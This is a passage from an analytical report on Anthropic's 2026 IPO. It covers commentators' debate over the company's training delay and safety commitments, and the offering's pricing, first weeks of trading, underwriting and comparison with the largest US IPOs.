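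Amodei acknowledged that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he added that a company that is behind can still raise other companies' standards to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that if Anthropic can lead on safety from second place, it has less reason to race for first. He also considered Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so having rivals copy them would not achieve much.

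The money from the IPO therefore helps safety only if Anthropic's influence on its rivals outweighs the speed it adds to the race. Amodei's hiring story is evidence of this influence, but he did not measure it, and nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

Public ownership also brings more scrutiny from analysts, journalists and campaigners. The Center for AI Safety timed its statement to the offering, when many people were paying attention. But most analysts will look more closely at sales than at alignment. Evaluators working inside the company are better placed to judge its safety, and Anthropic did not need to go public to invite them in.

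### The announcement of 30 November

Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was still not satisfied with the model's safety and security by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) listed this pause among several voluntary steps.

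As another of those steps, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The company called this an experiment. Amodei wanted the law to impose a longer wait on every company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work indefinitely, mainly from teams that build and run its models. The further group of more than 100 included several senior leaders. A hundred people are only about 2% of the workforce but probably a much larger share of the teams they left.

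Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wanted the power to block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

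Such a law would reduce the conflict between safety and stockholders' interests, because a company that delayed a release would no longer lose customers to a competitor. It could also benefit Anthropic if smaller rivals found the rules harder to afford, which gives some support to the charge of self-serving lobbying. But Amodei opposed using a federal law to stop states from going further, and he wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. A company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to take either position. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both points.

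### How much time the delay buys

In his essay, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, looked instead at the delay's effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate a median effect of only two to three days. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

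The two claims are compatible because Anthropic is delaying one stage of building one model while its other research continues. Customers might wait six weeks longer for that model while the work on its successors hardly slows.

The waiting period could matter more because it would apply again with each new model. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates for two milestones. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that these periods stay in force while AI progress accelerates. All the estimates are very uncertain.

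| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, as Amodei proposes by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a loss of human control, six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days. That is three to six times the forecasters' estimates. Häggström deliberately made the generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits, whereas a real company could continue its research with older models.

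Häggström found even 84 days almost absurdly short. Lifland welcomed the 14-day wait as useful practice and called its effect "non-negligible", but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

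### Whether Anthropic should stop alone

Häggström argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Others were already debating this position under the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Häggström listed the blogger Scott Alexander as an opponent, and Mowshowitz and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin as supporters.

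Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He argued that if the transition to very powerful AI has about an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead, but only 60% with a competitor in the lead, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible.

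The other side can reply that stopping might persuade others to stop. On Dearnaley's numbers, if a coordinated slowdown had a 95% chance of going well, stopping alone would be the better bet only if it had more than about a 57% chance of causing that slowdown. If Anthropic's leadership raised the chance of success only from 60% to 65%, the threshold would fall to about 14%. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement also dispute.

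### Which readings the delay supports

The announcement counts against the simplest prediction about the listing, that Anthropic would put growth first as soon as it had public stockholders. Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened afterward, which counts against the idea that investors always punish caution.

One morning's trading is weak evidence, though. Rumors the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption may also have attracted buyers. Investors might react differently to a delay that let a competitor take the lead. Dearnaley noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn, so this delay would have hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than usual.

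If this was the delay that EconoTimes found in the prospectus, Anthropic chose it while still private, and partly for commercial reasons. The announcement would then show that Anthropic kept to its decision after listing, but not that it would make the same decision once it had public stockholders.

Another commenter on LessWrong, Archimedes, suspected "safety-washing": Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and need its computers for the next stage of their development, so it would give up little by pausing. Jacob Young replied that someone would probably expose such a deception. The listing strengthens that reply, since investors who bought shares because of a false statement could sue. But Anthropic could still truthfully describe a delay that was convenient anyway, and outsiders cannot see its training schedule.

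Mowshowitz's October reading of the filing holds up fairly well. Anthropic took some steps alone, which is more than the filing had led Mowshowitz to expect. But it left the much longer waiting period to legislation, and if the forecasters' estimate of two to three days is right, the training delay barely slows the race. The announcement also fits the complaint that Anthropic had played down its willingness to pay for safety, because in November Amodei publicly described more costly measures than Mowshowitz had found in the prospectus.

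None of this yet tests the critics' third step, which is about what Anthropic does when safety is expensive and its stockholders object. In January, Anthropic must decide whether the next model is secure and well aligned enough to start pre-training. By then it will be a listed company, and extending the delay could cost it more than the first six weeks did.

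## Pricing at $83 and the first weeks of trading

On 18 November Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The price was $5 above the top of the range, and the company sold 155 million more shares than it had planned. The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, fell below $83 on their fourth, and reached a record high on 3 December.

### From the order book to $83

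By Sunday, 15 November, investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. That is about 5.8 billion shares, worth roughly $450 billion at $78 each. Much of this demand was probably inflated, and some investors may have been unwilling to pay more than $78. But Anthropic needed only about a sixth of those orders to be genuine at $83.

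Anthropic used the demand mostly to sell more shares. The offering raised $17.0 billion more than the 825 million shares originally planned would have raised at the top of the price range. The extra 155 million shares account for $12.9 billion of that, and the higher price on the original shares accounts for $4.1 billion. If the company had sold only 825 million shares, it could probably have charged more for each.

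The banks were also pricing the shares in a falling market, with the Nasdaq 100 down 13% from its peak in early October. Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) noted that several technology companies had recently dropped plans to go public. Investors were worried about AI companies' need for money, tougher regulation under the new Congress, and Nvidia, which had just ousted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. A price above the range is stronger evidence of demand in a falling market than in a rising one.

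Banks do not normally publish who received shares in an IPO. If total orders stayed near their Sunday level, the average client got about a sixth of what it asked for. Individuals seem to have received about 15% of the offering. In its prospectus, Anthropic urged buyers "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms", which suggests it wanted long-term shareholders. That may have meant turning away some clients who would have paid more but planned to sell quickly.

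The seven co-founders sold the same number of shares as planned, and at the higher price each received about $280 million before fees, instead of the $250 million they would have made at the middle of the range.

### The first day

Before trading began on 19 November, futures contracts on the shares pointed to a gain of about 25%, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Nasdaq sets a new stock's opening price in an auction that matches buy and sell orders collected beforehand, so the price could jump from $83 to $111.50 without the public having a chance to buy in between.

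EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the shares peaked at about $115 but were back near $97 roughly half an hour after the opening trade. They closed at $97.17, leaving investors who bought in the IPO up $14.17 a share and those who bought at the opening trade down $14.33.

Trading was heavy, with 312 million shares changing hands by 12:17 p.m. in New York, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. That equals almost a third of the shares in the offering, although some must have been traded more than once.

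The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the exchange, was up 1.5% shortly after the market opened but ended the day down 2.3%. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that major US indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI. Anthropic's shares fell 13% from the opening trade, more than three times as much as they would have if they had simply moved with the Nasdaq Composite.

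### Below $83 and back above $100

Anthropic's shares fell by roughly another 10% on Friday, 20 November, judging by later reports of their price. On Monday, Nvidia reinstated Huang and its shares jumped 30%. Most large technology stocks also rose, but Anthropic's did not move, Dina reported.

Anthropic's shares first fell below the offer price on Tuesday, 24 November. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports a low of $75.61 and a close of $81.91. The cause was unclear. Dan Ives, the analyst who had recommended a starting valuation of about $1 trillion, said investors were adding risk "to other names" (quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). His explanation fits Monday's trading, when money went into other technology stocks.

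Peter Andersen of the investment firm Andersen Capital Management thought Anthropic had probably been overpriced, like most IPOs, and called the fall below $83 "the real price discovery". Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) cites Reuters for the remark. The shares touched $73.85 later that week, 11% below the offer price, but then made double-digit gains on two consecutive trading days. They closed at $106.45 on Monday, 30 November, well above the offer price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

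Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model that same Monday. The early gain of roughly 7% that Nolan reported had grown to about 16% by the close. The rally had begun on Friday, before the announcement, so Monday's gain is not clear evidence that investors liked the delay.

Index funds may also have pushed up the price that Monday. An index fund buys the shares in a published list, such as an index from the firm MSCI, and has to buy a newly added company whatever its price. MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global standard indexes as of the close on 30 November. The research firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered, or roughly 300 million. Because the date was public, other traders could buy beforehand, hoping to sell to the funds.

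Index buying does not explain the whole recovery, because the shares kept rising afterward. They reached $123.18 during trading on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's coming addition to the Nasdaq 100 could lift the shares further.

At $123.18 a share, Anthropic was worth about $2.25 trillion fully diluted, more than the $2 trillion its backers had predicted in August. Their prediction was too high for the IPO price, but the shares had already briefly passed that valuation on the first day of trading.

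Nearly all the analysts who published early were positive. On the first day of trading, the average price target among five who recommended buying was about $116. A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year. The investment bank Needham set the highest early target, $150. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global began coverage without a target or a recommendation. Three more firms, Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, published favorable reports around the time the shares fell below $83.

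None of these targets predicted a fall to $74 or a rise past $116 within two weeks. The first-day reports came only from firms outside the offering, because analysts at the underwriting banks customarily wait about 25 days before publishing, in this case until mid-December.

### The underwriters' option

The banks had 30 days to decide whether to buy their extra 147 million shares. They had bought all of them by 20 November, when Anthropic closed the sale. Their purchase brought the company another $12.2 billion and raised the total offering to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees.

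Dina reported that a former head of equity capital markets at Bank of America called the early use of the option "somewhat opportunistic". The timing mattered because, until banks use the option, they can support a weak share price by buying the extra shares on the exchange instead of from the company.

If the banks had waited until 24 November, they could have paid about $80 for shares they had already sold to clients at $83. Their buying would have slowed the fall in the price, and they would have made about $3 a share. But Anthropic would have sold them fewer extra shares, or none. By using the option earlier, the banks ensured that Anthropic received the money for those shares, but they gave up most of their ability to support the price, unless they had sold clients even more shares than the option covered.

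Anthropic had negotiated to pay the banks no fees on the extra shares, a concession that the IPO researcher Jay Ritter doubted most companies could get. The banks earned more than $500 million in fees on the other shares, which is less than 0.7% of the money raised.

According to Reuters, Anthropic also limited some banks to four senior bankers each and asked banks to keep their core deal staff from working with rivals, including OpenAI, for six months after the listing. A company with this much power over its banks is less likely to have let them set a low price mainly to please their clients.

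### Why new shares tend to rise

Underpricing, or selling shares in an IPO for less than they fetch once trading begins, is normal. In Ritter's data, US IPOs since 1980 have risen by an average of about 19% on their first day, so Anthropic's 17% rise was close to average.

One explanation is that the discount pays large investors for revealing that they would accept a higher price. A fund that has studied a company carefully may think its shares are worth $15 when the price range is $10 to $12. If the fund tells the banks this and they raise the price to $15, the fund gains nothing by being honest and will keep quiet next time. If they raise the price only to $13, the fund makes $2 on each share it receives.

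This also explains why shares priced above their range tend to rise the most. When banks hear good news during the roadshow, they raise the offer price, but by less than the news justifies. Kathleen Weiss Hanley documented this pattern among US IPOs of the 1980s in *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993). An offer price above the range therefore suggests that the banks heard good news and that the price does not yet fully reflect it.

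Anthropic's first day fits the pattern. Its offer price was $9 above the middle of the range, and its first-day close was $23.17 above the middle, so the offer price had moved about 39% of the way from the middle of the range to the close.

But 17% is a small rise for an IPO priced above its range. In Ritter's data, the average for such offerings is around 50%, although the internet boom of 1999 and 2000 inflates that figure. The falling market and the decision to sell 155 million more shares probably limited Anthropic's rise. Investors had also been studying the company for months, so the banks may have had less private knowledge to pay for.

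In 1986, the economist Kevin Rock proposed another explanation, that banks have to price IPOs lower on the whole to keep less-informed investors coming back. Suppose a small investor orders 100 shares at $10 in each of two IPOs. Well-informed funds want the first, so the investor gets only 20 shares, which rise to $12. The funds avoid the second, so the investor gets all 100, which fall to $9. The investor makes $40 on the first and loses $100 on the second, even though the two stocks rose by 5% on average.

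A low price also protects the company and its banks from lawsuits, since buyers who have made money have no losses to claim.

### The money left on the table

Bankers call the cost of underpricing "money left on the table". It is the first-day gain per share times the number of shares sold. Anthropic's shares gained $14.17 on the first day, which comes to $13.9 billion across the 980 million sold. About $335 million of that came from the founders' shares, or $48 million per founder.

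Ritter's estimate of roughly $20 billion is higher, perhaps because it covers more shares. Including the underwriters' option raises the sum to $16.0 billion, and adding the 313 million shares bought by suppliers, who also paid $83, raises it to $20.4 billion.

The existing owners bore this cost by giving up a larger part of the company than they needed to, though no cash left Anthropic's bank account. At $97.17 a share, Anthropic and the founders could have raised the same $81.3 billion by selling 837 million shares instead of 980 million, a difference of about 1% of the company.

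The calculation also depends on the day chosen. The table repeats it for the 980 million shares at four prices.

| Price used | Share price | Gain or loss from $83 | Left on the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $28.50 | $27.9 billion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $14.17 | $13.9 billion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | −$1.09 | −$1.1 billion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $23.45 | $23.0 billion |

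On 24 November, Anthropic appeared to have priced its shares slightly too high, but six days later it appeared to have underpriced the offering by $23 billion. Its business cannot have changed that much in six days, so at least one of the market prices on those dates was a poor measure of what the company was worth.

Any market price is also an imperfect guide to what Anthropic could have charged. The closing price on the first day is what buyers paid for the last few shares traded, whereas Anthropic had to find buyers for 980 million at once. Some of the people who bought at $97 wanted only a few shares, and the banks might have had to accept a much lower price to sell the rest. The true cost of underpricing on the first day was therefore probably below $13.9 billion, though probably above zero, given how many orders the banks had to turn down or cut.

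### When staff and early investors can sell

Even with the underwriters' option, the offering came to only about 8% of Anthropic's outstanding shares. Most of the rest could not yet be sold, largely because of lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell. Without them, employees and early investors could sell large numbers of shares in the first week, and IPO buyers who expected this would pay less.

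Lock-ups can also make a share price less stable. When few shares are available to trade, a fairly small number of eager buyers or worried sellers can move the price a long way. This may be part of the reason Anthropic's shares fell to $74 and rose to $123 within about a week.

Anthropic relaxed the restriction for its staff, letting employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, as long as the shares had vested. Staff held options on about 1.77 billion shares. If all of these had vested, 10% would be about 177 million shares, or 18% of the number sold in the IPO. The actual limit depends on how many options had vested and how many shares employees already owned.

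Letting staff sell early gave them some cash and put more shares on the market when demand was strongest. It may also have contributed to the fall from $111.50, though no published figures show how much employees sold that morning. Employees could still sell the other 90% of their holdings later.

The usual 180-day lock-up would end in mid-May 2027. Companies often release shares in stages, for example after they publish quarterly results, so that holders don't all sell at once.

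Investors know in advance when a lock-up ends, so they can allow for the extra shares in what they pay beforehand. The price should then fall mainly if holders sell more than the market expected. How much Anthropic's holders will sell is hard to predict, because many employees have become rich on paper within a few years and the founders have pledged to give most of their stock away. Charities that receive the stock may want to sell it to fund their work.

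## Comparison with the largest IPOs in US history

Anthropic's IPO raised more money than any other on record. But SpaceX had a higher valuation at its IPO, and in most other large IPOs, the company sold a larger stake.

### How to measure the size of an IPO

IPOs are usually ranked by the money raised, which is the offer price times the number of shares sold. Rankings often leave out the extra shares that banks have the option to buy, because nobody knows on the night of pricing whether they will buy them. Including those shares gives a better idea of what investors eventually paid. Adjusting for inflation makes IPOs from different decades easier to compare.

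An IPO can raise a lot of money because the company is very valuable or because its owners sell a large part of it.

The table shows the ten largest US IPOs in *All Time Largest U.S. IPOs by Deal Size*, a ranking by the research firm Renaissance Capital. The ranking excludes money raised through the underwriting banks' option to buy extra shares, and it does not adjust for inflation. The last column divides the money raised by the company's value at the offer price.

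| Company | Year | Money raised | Company value | Part sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2026 | $81.3 billion | $1,377 billion | 6% |
| SpaceX | 2026 | $75.0 billion | $1,745 billion | 4% |
| SK hynix (memory chips) | 2026 | $26.5 billion | $1,086 billion | 2% |
| Alibaba (online retail) | 2014 | $21.8 billion | $175 billion | 12% |
| Visa | 2008 | $17.9 billion | $34 billion | 53% |
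| Enel (electricity) | 1999 | $16.5 billion | $55 billion | 30% |
| Facebook | 2012 | $16.0 billion | $104 billion | 15% |
| General Motors | 2010 | $15.8 billion | $62 billion | 25% |
| Deutsche Telekom | 1996 | $13.0 billion | $50 billion | 26% |
| Rivian (electric vehicles) | 2021 | $11.9 billion | $76 billion | 16% |

Visa comes fifth by money raised, last by value and first by the part of the company sold. Anthropic comes first, second and eighth.

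Anthropic could hardly have sold as large a share of itself as Visa's 53%, which would have cost buyers about $720 billion. In Fortune (2019), Kathleen Smith of Renaissance thought the year's IPOs might together raise a record sum of more than $100 billion. Anthropic's offering alone raised close to $100 billion once the banks used their option to buy more shares.

Adjusting for inflation changes the order below the top two. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1999 and risen by about 40% since 2014. In today's money, Enel raised about $33 billion and Alibaba about $30 billion, both more than SK hynix but far less than SpaceX or Anthropic.

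The list also depends on what counts as an IPO. SK hynix's New York offering was not its first sale of shares to the public, because it had already traded in Seoul for decades. Renaissance Capital counts such listings anyway, and its *All Time Largest Global IPOs by Deal Size* includes Alibaba twice, for New York in 2014 and Hong Kong in 2019. Enel and Deutsche Telekom were European state companies that listed in New York as well as at home. A list limited to American companies selling shares to the public for the first time would put Visa third.

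In some IPOs, much of the money raised goes to existing stockholders. They sold more than half of the shares in Facebook's IPO and all the common stock in General Motors'. Anthropic would still rank above SpaceX without the founders' shares, since the company sold $79.4 billion of stock before the option, compared with SpaceX's $75.0 billion.

### How Anthropic passed SpaceX

Until June 2026, the oil company Saudi Aramco held the world record for its 2019 IPO on the Saudi exchange. It raised $25.6 billion, or about $29.4 billion with the over-allotment option, according to Fox Business' *SpaceX set a new record for IPOs*. Alibaba held the US record, with $21.8 billion, or $25 billion with the option.

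SpaceX raised nearly three times as much as Aramco. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135, a price it had announced in advance instead of a range. Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX prices record-setting $75 billion IPO at $135, as expected* (2026) reported that the offering raised more than all IPOs in 2024 and 2025 combined, presumably counting only the US market.

The next table compares SpaceX's offering with successive versions of Anthropic's. The fourth row is hypothetical and combines Anthropic's original number of shares with its final price.

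| Offering | Without the option | With the full option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX, June | $75.0 billion | $86.25 billion |
| Anthropic, withdrawn terms of 9 November, at $80 | $69.3 billion | $79.7 billion |
| Anthropic, terms of 10 November, at $78 | $64.4 billion | $74.0 billion |
| Anthropic, 825 million shares at $83 | $68.5 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Anthropic, as sold | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |

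On the terms of 10 November, Anthropic's offering would have been the second-largest IPO in US history, after SpaceX's. Even with its option exercised in full, Anthropic would have raised $1 billion less than SpaceX did without one.

The offering would not have broken the record under the withdrawn terms either, if both totals include the option. This weakens the Wall Street theory that Anthropic changed its terms to avoid overtaking SpaceX.

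Anthropic took the record only because it enlarged the offering. Even at the higher price of $83, it needed to sell about 904 million shares to pass SpaceX's $75 billion. It finished about 8.5% ahead, with or without the over-allotment option.

SpaceX's IPO raised $86.25 billion before fees and expenses, from 638,888,888 shares sold at $135 each. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) put the gross proceeds at $85.7 billion, and headlines repeated that figure, but SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives $85.7 billion as the amount left after fees and expenses. SpaceX's banks took no fee on their option shares, a concession Anthropic later won as well.

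### Whether the suppliers' $26 billion counts

Early reports of a record relied on counting the private placement. When the price leaked on 18 November, Dina did not yet know how many extra shares Anthropic had sold and estimated that the IPO would raise at least $68 billion. Adding the suppliers' $26 billion private placement brought the total to more than $94 billion, which Dina described as beating SpaceX. The IPO eventually raised $81.3 billion, enough to beat SpaceX without the placement, but $68 billion would not have been. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, reported the full amount.

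The placement could arguably be included, because the suppliers paid the same price as the public and their purchase closed on the same day. Anthropic also gave a combined total of $119.5 billion, though it reported the two sales separately.

But the public could not take part in the placement, and Anthropic had apparently agreed to most of it months earlier. Counting that money would also make comparisons with older IPOs less fair. General Motors sold more than $4 billion of preferred stock alongside its 2010 IPO, and Renaissance leaves both that sale and Anthropic's placement out of its ranking.

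The placement therefore belongs in a total of the cash Anthropic raised that week, but not in a ranking of IPOs.

### Which company was worth more

SpaceX was worth more than Anthropic at its offer price, by a wider margin than the usual comparison shows. Dina cited a ranking that put Anthropic second, at about $1.5 trillion, behind SpaceX at $1.77 trillion. But the Anthropic figure is fully diluted, while the SpaceX figure counts only shares outstanding, as Fortune (2026) explained in June.

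| Shares counted | Anthropic at $83 | SpaceX at $135 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding | $1.10 trillion | $1.77 trillion |
| Fully diluted | $1.51 trillion | About $1.85 trillion |

The SpaceX prospectus lists options on about 492 million shares and unvested stock awards for about 153 million. Including these by the treasury stock method raises SpaceX's value by about 5%, compared with 37% for Anthropic. SpaceX was worth about 61% more than Anthropic based on shares outstanding and about 23% more on a fully diluted basis. The diluted SpaceX figure excludes shares the company might issue to complete two acquisitions.

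SpaceX's outstanding shares also include 1.3 billion restricted shares held by its chief executive, Elon Musk, who can already vote them but has yet to earn them. Most vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market-value targets and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market-value targets and very large data centers in space. Without these shares, SpaceX's basic value would have been about $1.59 trillion.

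Renaissance's valuation of $1,377 billion for Anthropic matches the one based on the diluted share count, excluding Amazon's remaining notes. Anthropic ranks second on the US list by that count or by all shares outstanding. It would fall to third, behind SK hynix, if the count also excluded the shares in its Public Benefit Fund.

Worldwide, Anthropic ranks no higher than third. Renaissance valued Saudi Aramco at $1,707 billion in 2019, more than Anthropic's value at $83 a share by any of these counts. The Straits Times was therefore wrong to call Anthropic the second company to debut at a value above $1 trillion, unless it meant only US listings.

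The Straits Times also mixed share counts by comparing Anthropic's fully diluted value after the first day of trading with SpaceX's $2.1 trillion, which counts only shares outstanding. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a figure that fits Anthropic's shares outstanding, which makes it better for that comparison.

### The businesses behind the prices

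Anthropic listed with more revenue than SpaceX, faster growth and a smaller operating loss relative to revenue. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), the company had an operating loss of $2.6 billion in 2025, or 14% of revenue. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, its operating loss was $1.9 billion, or 41% of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was about 4% of revenue over nine months.

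The next table compares the two companies with Alibaba and Facebook. Revenue is for the last full year before each IPO, except Anthropic's, which is an estimate for the 12 months to September 2026. Anthropic's growth rate is for its latest quarter, and its net result covers nine months.

| Company | Revenue | Growth | Net profit | Value divided by revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | About $35 billion | About 12-fold | −$104.0 billion | 39 |
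| SpaceX | $18.7 billion | 33% | −$4.9 billion | 94 |
| Alibaba | $8.4 billion | 52% | $3.8 billion | 21 |
| Facebook | $3.7 billion | 88% | $1.0 billion | 28 |

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculated the multiple for SpaceX. The others use Renaissance's valuations.

Buyers paid more for each dollar of Anthropic's past revenue than for Facebook's or Alibaba's, but less than half as much as for SpaceX's. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that its price-to-revenue multiple falls from 39 to about 20 if third-quarter sales are scaled up to a year. SpaceX's multiple hardly changes, because its growth had slowed to 15% by early 2026.

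SpaceX's past results cannot justify such a high price, so its buyers must have been paying for the future results they expected. For example, the company planned to put AI data centers in orbit, though it told investors that this technology might never succeed commercially. Timing may also have mattered, since Anthropic sold its shares while technology stocks were falling.

Some of the largest US IPOs came from companies with little else in common. Facebook and Alibaba were already very profitable when they listed, while Rivian had only just begun delivering vehicles and had almost no revenue. General Motors had huge sales, but it had been through bankruptcy the year before and was paying back a government rescue.

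### What happened to buyers afterward

The two record offerings of 2026 had ordinary first-day gains. SpaceX rose 19%, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO raises US$85.7 billion as underwriters exercise greenshoe option*, and Anthropic rose 17%. On 4 September, nearly three months after listing, SpaceX closed at $147.95, about 10% above its offer price. Both companies have been listed for less than a year.

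The table shows what happened to five older companies in the top ten. Both columns compare the share price with the offer price.

| Company | Offer price | After one day | After one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | $68 | Up 38% | Down about 3% |
| Visa | $44 | Up 28% | Up more than 20% |
| Facebook | $38 | Up 1% | Down 31% |
| General Motors | $33 | Up 4% | Down about a third |
| Rivian | $78 | Up 29% | Down more than half |

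All five rose on the first day, by an average of 20%, which is close to the average for US IPOs of all sizes. Four of the five were below their offer price a year later. Investors who bought Alibaba at the end of its first day lost about 30% over the year, while those who bought in the IPO lost 3%.

Five companies are far too few to show that very large IPOs are bad investments. If each had an even chance of being above or below its offer price after a year, at least four of the five would be below it about 19% of the time.

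Returns after an IPO also depend on the state of the market. Visa gained more than 20% while the US stock market fell by about 40% in the financial crisis, so its gain understates how well it did. Companies may choose to list when investors are unusually keen, which would lower later returns whatever the size of the IPO. Kiplinger's *The 25 Biggest U.S. IPOs of All Time* gives the example of the investment firm Blackstone, which listed near the peak of the private-equity boom in 2007, a year before the financial crisis.

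A large IPO's first-year return can differ sharply from its longer-term return. Facebook, now Meta, lost almost a third of its value in its first year, but the California broadcaster KEYT lists it among the five very large IPOs with the highest total returns, along with Visa and General Motors. The Japanese phone company NTT DoCoMo was up 47% a year after its 1998 IPO but 48% below the offer price two years later.

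These cases show that shares can rise or fall sharply after a very large IPO, and that a strong first day does not guarantee a good first year. They are not a basis for estimating how likely Anthropic's shares are to do well, especially as no earlier company in the group combined such fast growth with such large computing commitments.

SpaceX, SK hynix and Anthropic raised about $183 billion between them in just over five months of 2026, and all three depend on spending on AI. SK hynix makes memory for AI chips, and SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic. If AI spending falls, all three stocks could fall together, so their results will provide less evidence about how large offerings perform than the results of three unrelated companies would.
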